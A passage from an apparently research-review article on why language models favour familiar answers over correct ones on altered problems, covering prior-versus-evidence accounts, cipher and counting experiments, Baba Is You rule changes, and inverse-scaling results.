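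Marking errors can also make a prompt look harmful. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers to CORE-100 questions after telling it about the constraint. When the constraint was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors. Poor marking might help explain why three of the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), found far more harm from similar prompts in another experiment. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, they report that such prompts widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by 44 to 47 points on average. The next section covers their search for the constraint inside two models.

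### Small experiments with one question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested prompts for the car-wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The car wash was 100 metres away, and the model had 20 attempts per prompt. One prompt used STAR, a job-interview method, and had the model describe the situation, task, action and result. Another gave the model facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home.

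| Prompt | Answered "drive" (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0 |
| Told to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

The difference between 17 and 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 19 and 20 is a single attempt, though Jo credits the further background with those five percentage points. Even for STAR alone, the 95% interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 64% to 95%.

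Jo attributes STAR's success to making the model write down its goal before it answers. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task mainly in terms of the car, while in the three failures it had described getting the person there. This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test an errand that doesn't need the car. If STAR also makes the model recommend driving to buy a gift card, part of the gain comes from a shift in preference toward driving.

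In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo repeated the STAR prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo then put the same STAR instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a working interview-coaching product. The model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo thinks this happened because the longer prompt made the model more likely to answer before reasoning. In one separate trial, the response began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. But the longer prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep answers short, and Jo did not test the order separately. Jo also did not give Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so we don't know how much of its perfect score came from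 the prompt.

The same model can give opposite results on nearly the same question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the 100-metre question that Li and colleagues tried, but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten repeated runs. The distance, the wording and the way of answering differed between the two studies. One question can show that a model sometimes fails, but not how well it handles unstated conditions or whether a prompt has improved this.

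### Restored reasoning or a shifted preference

A prompt that gets more models to recommend driving to the car wash may help them recall a fact, such as that the car has to be there. It may call up a method, such as checking what a goal requires before choosing. Or it may just bias them toward driving. Under the working definitions, only calling up a method activates a reasoning strategy.

The best way to detect a shifted preference for driving is to ask the same question about an errand that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card. If the prompt makes the model recommend driving more often for that errand too, some of the prompt's effect is unrelated to where the car needs to be. If the model recommends driving more often only when the errand requires the car, the prompt has improved the model's use of that constraint, but this doesn't show whether the prompt supplied a missing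 consideration or a better procedure.

Researchers can test whether a model fails to supply the unstated fact or fails to use it by stating the fact in the question. Li and colleagues added a relevant clause, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", to one version of each question and an irrelevant clause of similar length to another. Accuracy was higher with the relevant clause than with the irrelevant one, by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 points for Qwen3-32B. With the relevant clause, all three models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. They could use the fact when it was stated, so their main difficulty was probably supplying it themselves.

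Jo's experiment points the other way, because facts about the user helped much less than STAR did. But those facts included the car's location and omitted the requirement that it be at the car wash. A fairer comparison would state that requirement in one prompt and use STAR in another. If STAR still did better, or if it also helped with unrelated constraints such as closing times, that would be evidence that STAR had called up a useful procedure.

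A model's written reasons are weaker evidence, since Sonar's responses used the same argument for opposite answers. Researchers could test whether the reasons affect the answer by writing the start of the response themselves and letting the model finish it. Half the attempts could include a line saying the task is to get the car to the car wash, and the other half a line saying it is to get the person there. Wang and colleagues used the same method to test opening words.

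The SaliTrap prompts still need a test of this kind. Replacing the open funnel with a bucket would make the sand request feasible without changing the numbers. If GLM-5.1 still worked out the number of trips after being told to check the requirements first, the prompt would have improved its judgement of which requests are feasible. A refusal would mean the prompt had only made it more likely to refuse, whether or not the request was feasible.

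## Why the familiar answer wins

In many of the failures on altered puzzles and everyday errands, the model had the information it needed and still gave the usual answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, traced such failures to next-token prediction. They used Bayes' rule to split an answer's probability into two factors:

P(answer | problem) ∝ P(answer) × P(problem | answer)

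The first factor on the right is the answer's prior. The second is its fit, or how well the problem's details match that answer. This is the same rule used earlier to weigh whole tasks, now applied to single answers.

Suppose someone changes one condition of a famous riddle. The new condition favours the right answer by 20 to 1, but the old answer is so common in the training text that its prior probability is 1,000 times as high. The odds are then 1,000/20, or 50 to 1, in favour of the old answer. A model that samples its answers will give the right one about once in 51 attempts, and at temperature zero it never will. The model seems to have ignored the change, even though the change raised the odds of the right answer 20-fold.

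McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it computed these two numbers and multiplied them, not that it actually does so. This claim makes it easy to explain any error after the fact by assuming a strong enough prior, so a proper test has to estimate the prior separately from the errors.

### The same cipher with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx". McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode sentences written with a shift of 13. Some were ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and others were unlikely, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Both kinds take the same steps to decode, but GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and only 13% of the unlikely ones.

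Only one sentence fits each coded message, so the prior would make no difference to a model that judged the fit perfectly. If a model judges the fit imperfectly, other sentences still seem possible, and the prior helps decide between them. In one case, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Trouble with spelling is unlikely to explain the difference, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. The same pattern appeared when the task was to reverse the order of a list of words, which involves no spelling. GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time when the correct answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

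Language models favor familiar methods as well as familiar answers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2. A problem with a changed rule can therefore be hard in two ways, because the model is biased toward both the usual answer and the usual method.

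Reward training reduces these effects but does not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely. It did much better than older models on rare versions of familiar tasks, and a difference between the rare and common versions appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder.

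### "Infidel" and "infield"

The clearest example of a prior overriding a model's own work comes from Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. They gave the coded word "jogjefm" to an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The model correctly decoded the letters one at a time as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then answered "infield".

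The error happened at a single token. "Infidel" should have started with the token "inf", but the model produced the more common "in" and continued with "field". All the evidence was already in the text, so the model must have been able to decode the word.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on counting a row of identical letters and on forming acronyms. In counting, its answers were strongly biased toward multiples of ten, and it was never right for most other lengths. They tried two remedies. One added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and the other lightly fine-tuned either the whole network or a single layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

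| Task | Unchanged | With the added instruction | Whole network trained | Best single layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 72.3 |
| Shift cipher | 31.9 | 34.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Acronyms | 12.8 | 46.3 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

The instruction contains no information about how many letters are in a row, but it made counting four times as accurate. A model that only avoided round numbers would have had to guess among nearby numbers and would rarely have been right. By the working definitions, this improvement is activation. However, the instruction may have made the model count more carefully rather than weakening the prior directly.

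The general instruction hardly helped with the cipher, possibly because the model was already decoding letter by letter and usually went wrong only when it joined the letters into a word. Such an instruction may have little influence on a choice between "in" and "inf".

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples whose answers never appeared as answers in the test. The model could not have learned to answer "43" correctly in the test just by saying "43" more often in training, so it had to be able to tell a row of 43 letters from a row of 42. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network already contained the information it needed and that training let the model use it.

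This conclusion is most convincing for the cipher, because the model often wrote out the right letters before it had any extra training. It is less convincing for counting, because the training went over 2,000 to 8,000 examples 50 times, which might be enough to teach a simple counting procedure. Training helped much less with multiplication and with writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is especially familiar. This supports the conclusion, but those tasks may also just be harder to learn.

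Linear probes seemed to find the answers inside the network when training and test answers overlapped, but their accuracy fell to about zero when the two sets of answers were separate. The probes had apparently learned the task themselves, so their results did not settle the matter.

### Where the prior appears in the network

To find the prior inside the network, Zhang and colleagues had the model guess the answer to a cipher before it saw the coded word, so its ranking of possible answers could reflect only the prior. They then gave it real ciphers and used the logit lens, a method that turns the activity in a middle layer into a ranking of tokens, as if that layer were the last. They compared the ranking from each of the network's 32 layers with the prior ranking.

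The prior's influence varied between layers. In most layers, the rankings matched to a significant degree either on every question or on none. This suggests some layers handle the details of the problem with little influence from the prior. Training a single layer worked best on one of the earlier layers.

Matching rankings do not prove that those layers cause the errors, and attempts to remove the prior directly mostly failed. One attempt shifted the network's activity along a direction that had made other models favour the prompt over stored knowledge, but this lowered accuracy on both counting and acronyms. Removing a direction related to word frequency raised accuracy on counting from 11.5% to 19.8% but lowered it on acronyms from 12.8% to 6.7%. The prior's effect on the answer is evidently too complicated to control by adjusting one direction.

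### A constraint that the model registers but does not use

Li and colleagues tested whether models have knowledge they don't use when answering questions like the car-wash one, where the deciding constraint is unstated. They trained linear probes to predict whether the constraint applied from a network's activity at the end of the question. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen's own answers were right about 76% of the time, whether or not the constraint applied. GPT-OSS's answers were right 77% of the time when it applied and 87% when it didn't, so the probe had a much smaller advantage for that model.

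A probe may pick up on systematic differences in wording between the two versions of each question. To test whether the information could affect the answer, Li and colleagues recorded the model's activity when the prompt stated the constraint. They then copied that activity into the model while it processed the version that didn't.

In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average log-odds of the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78, or from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. Copying the same activity into the version where the constraint did not apply lowered the log-odds by only 0.84. They should have fallen much further if the copied activity had simply carried the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, copying had almost no effect on either version.

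Li and colleagues conclude that these models have information about the constraint, but that it does not affect the decision. Their experiment shows that Qwen can use the information once it is in the right form. But the copied activity came from a prompt that supplied the constraint, so the experiment does not show that Qwen already had the information in that form. In GPT-OSS, they changed only one layer at one token, so the relevant information may have been elsewhere.

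### A game with changeable rules

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are blocks of text on the board. Walls stop the player as long as three blocks spell WALL IS STOP. If the player pushes those blocks apart, the player can walk through walls. If the blocks spell WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls. Because the rules are always visible, the game is a good test of whether a model follows them when they contradict what words usually mean.

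Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, set up 45 situations in which the current rules called for one move and the usual meaning of a word suggested another. For example, a model might steer around lava although the board said LAVA IS SAFE. They measured

ΔP = P(logic) − P(prior)

where P(logic) is the probability of the move that the rules call for, and P(prior) is the probability of the move that the usual meaning suggests. A negative score means that the model leans towards the usual meaning. They gave the rules either in ordinary sentences or as code, with assignments such as 'Wall': 'You'.

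| Model | Weights | Rules in prose | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | +0.155 | +0.018 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | +0.030 | +0.091 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | +0.180 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | +0.484 | +0.098 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | +0.172 | +0.160 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | +0.089 | +0.252 |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | +0.091 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | −0.157 | +0.223 |
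| Llama-3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | +0.290 |

Larger models scored worse in all three families when the rules were written in prose, but better when the rules were written in code. Llama-3-70B went from −0.18 with prose to +0.29 with code. But code lowered the scores of the smallest Pythia and Qwen models. Removing a misleading association should not hurt a model, so code must have some other effect too.

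### What code changes

Code might activate the skill of working out what a program does. It might also avoid the conflict, because "wall" may have weaker associations as a label in a program than in a sentence. The losses in the smallest models fit the first explanation, since those models probably have little programming skill to activate.

Complete games allow a better comparison because Xu and colleagues also tested levels where the rules had their usual meanings. If writing code helped only by avoiding a conflict, it should make no difference on those levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that models solved by choosing moves directly and by writing a program.

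| Model | Usual rules, direct | Usual rules, program | Contrary rules, direct | Contrary rules, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 62.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.6 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.8 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 13.3 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2 | 71.1 | 13.3 | 31.1 |

Programs helped every model on levels with no conflict, and they helped the first three models at least as much there as under contrary rules. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from activating a general skill. Claude and Gemini gained more under contrary rules, which may mean that code also reduced the conflict for them. But there were only 45 levels of each kind, so the difference amounts to three or four levels.

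Every model still did worse under contrary rules when it wrote a program. People who had watched a tutorial solved 95.6% of the usual levels and 82.2% of the contrary ones, so part of the models' drop may be because the contrary levels are harder. Models also have priors about code. Thimmaiah and colleagues found that models often ran programs wrongly when + meant subtraction. Replacing "wall" and "lava" with invented words in both the prose and the code would help separate the two explanations for code's advantage. If the full advantage remained, avoiding the usual associations could not be the reason for it.

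Xu and colleagues also trained a model to follow contrary rules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 paired examples. Each pair had the same board but contradictory rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS. The model had to write a different program for each rule, so it could not work out what to write from the board's appearance alone. A separate search program then used the model's program to plan the moves.

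Under contrary rules, the success rate was 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.6% after training on pairs. On the usual levels, the rates were 88.9% and 93.3%. The paired training also gave double weight to the unusual member of each pair, so some of the extra gain may have come from that emphasis rather than the pairing.

### Why larger models do better on some tests and worse on others

Larger models seem worse at overriding a prior, judging by the scores in prose. In complete games, though, Qwen2.5-72B solved 6.7% of the contrary levels when choosing moves directly and 53.3% when writing programs, compared with 2.2% and 11.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Results on other tasks are similarly mixed.

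*Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a test in which the model must repeat a sentence exactly, even if it contains a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. In several model families, the very largest models showed signs of improving again. In the flipped-label experiments, though, larger models were better at following examples that contradicted their training.

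These results are compatible if priors and the effect of evidence both grow with model size. A larger model has learned more about which text is likely, so its priors are stronger. It is also better at using instructions and examples, so this evidence affects its answer more. Whether larger models are better at overriding their priors depends on which factor grows faster on a given task. The table illustrates this with invented odds.

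| Model | Prior for the familiar answer | Evidence for the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 to 1 | 20 to 1 | Right answer wins, 2 to 1 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | Familiar answer wins, 10 to 1 |
| Large | 10,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | Right answer wins, 10 to 1 |

Copying a sentence takes little skill, so a small model with a weak sense of correct English can do it well. A somewhat larger model gains little from copying better, while its preference for "priors" gets stronger. Flipped labels take more skill because the model has to work out a rule from the examples. Small models often cannot do that, so greater size helps from the start. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not measure skill and preference separately.

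Larger models can also do worse for reasons that may have nothing to do with priors. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The researchers chose these problems because large models did worse on them, which exaggerates the gap. Their selection did not depend on whether a problem had a misleading familiar answer.

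### When longer reasoning helps

A longer chain of thought can add evidence for the right answer or text from the familiar solution. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of both.

Researchers wrote trivial questions that sounded like famous paradoxes. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate. The models often began by comparing the question to the birthday paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's mathematics. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant puzzles to the question, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

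Gema and colleagues also repeated three older tests of strong priors on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. With longer reasoning, all three models got better at repeating sentences that contain mistakes. On a test that asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase, o3 and o4-mini improved, while Claude did worse with reasoning on than off, though longer reasoning did not lower its score further. On questions that redefine a symbol, such as setting π to 462, Claude improved and the other two stayed about the same.

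The older tests give exact instructions, so a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to check them. The paradox questions require the model to identify the kind of problem first. If it gets this wrong at the start, everything it writes afterwards adds support for the familiar solution. The two sets of tests used partly different models, which could explain some of the difference in results.

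Jang and colleagues measured this drift in their altered mathematics problems and puzzles. They checked whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was closer to the original problem's solution or to the altered problem's solution. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then dropped sharply. In wrong responses from reasoning models, the reasoning tended to resemble the original solution more as it went on.

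Li and colleagues report a much larger harm from reasoning on questions with unstated constraints. With thinking switched on, four models kept nearly the same accuracy when the constraint applied but fell to 22% or lower when it did not. Allowing 16,384 tokens instead of 256 made almost no difference. One of the four was DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought by default and had scored 76% on the same questions in the main test. So the drop may have come from another change in the procedure or from the marking, which was a problem in related experiments.

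### Other possible causes

A model may give a familiar answer because it has a strong prior, but also because it can't solve the changed problem, attends too little to the change, or follows a habit from post-training. The table shows what results to expect from each cause.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Strong prior | The more familiar the wrong answer is, the more often the model gives it, even if the required steps stay the same |
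| Missing ability | The model also fails when the same steps come with a new story or new symbols |
| Weak attention | The model leaves the change out of its reasoning, and pointing out the change fixes the answer |
| Post-training habit | The model did better before the training, or does better with the trained behaviour switched off |

The cipher results support the first prediction, because the steps were the same and only the probability of the answer differed. The memory test by Fascendini and colleagues also supports it, because models did worse on an altered riddle when they remembered the original better. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick that wasn't there, so many errors came from a familiar kind of reasoning and not necessarily from one memorised answer.

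Lack of ability is a poor general explanation for why models give the familiar answer. Models did better on the trivial chameleon puzzle and others like it when the puzzles had a new setting, and most ran programs more accurately with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar ones whose meanings had changed. But lack of ability does explain some failures. Most models solved fewer than one in five *Baba Is You* levels by choosing moves directly, even when the rules had their usual meanings, so their failures under contrary rules can't all be due to priors.

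The evidence that models fail because they miss a stated condition is mixed. On altered puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 took the conditions into account in 97.3% of responses, so missed conditions cannot explain most of its errors. DeepSeek V3, the related model without long reasoning, did so in only 80.0% of responses, yet it solved slightly more of the puzzles (54.0%, compared with 50.6% for R1). On altered AIME problems, however, switching on thinking lowered the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that took the conditions into account from 90.8% to 76.8%, so a missed condition probably did cause some of the errors there.

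Post-training clearly contributes in some models. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-235B lowered its score on altered puzzles from 64.5% to 38.0%, although the weights stayed the same. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which part of the training causes this. But the problem can occur without post-training, because the largest Pythia model had none and still leaned towards the usual meanings in *Baba Is You*.

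A habit from post-training can also act as a prior. If reward training mostly uses hard problems, it makes elaborate solutions more probable before the model has processed the details of the question. The wrong method then starts out more probable for an easy question that looks like a hard one, for much the same reason that "infield" started out more probable than "infidel".
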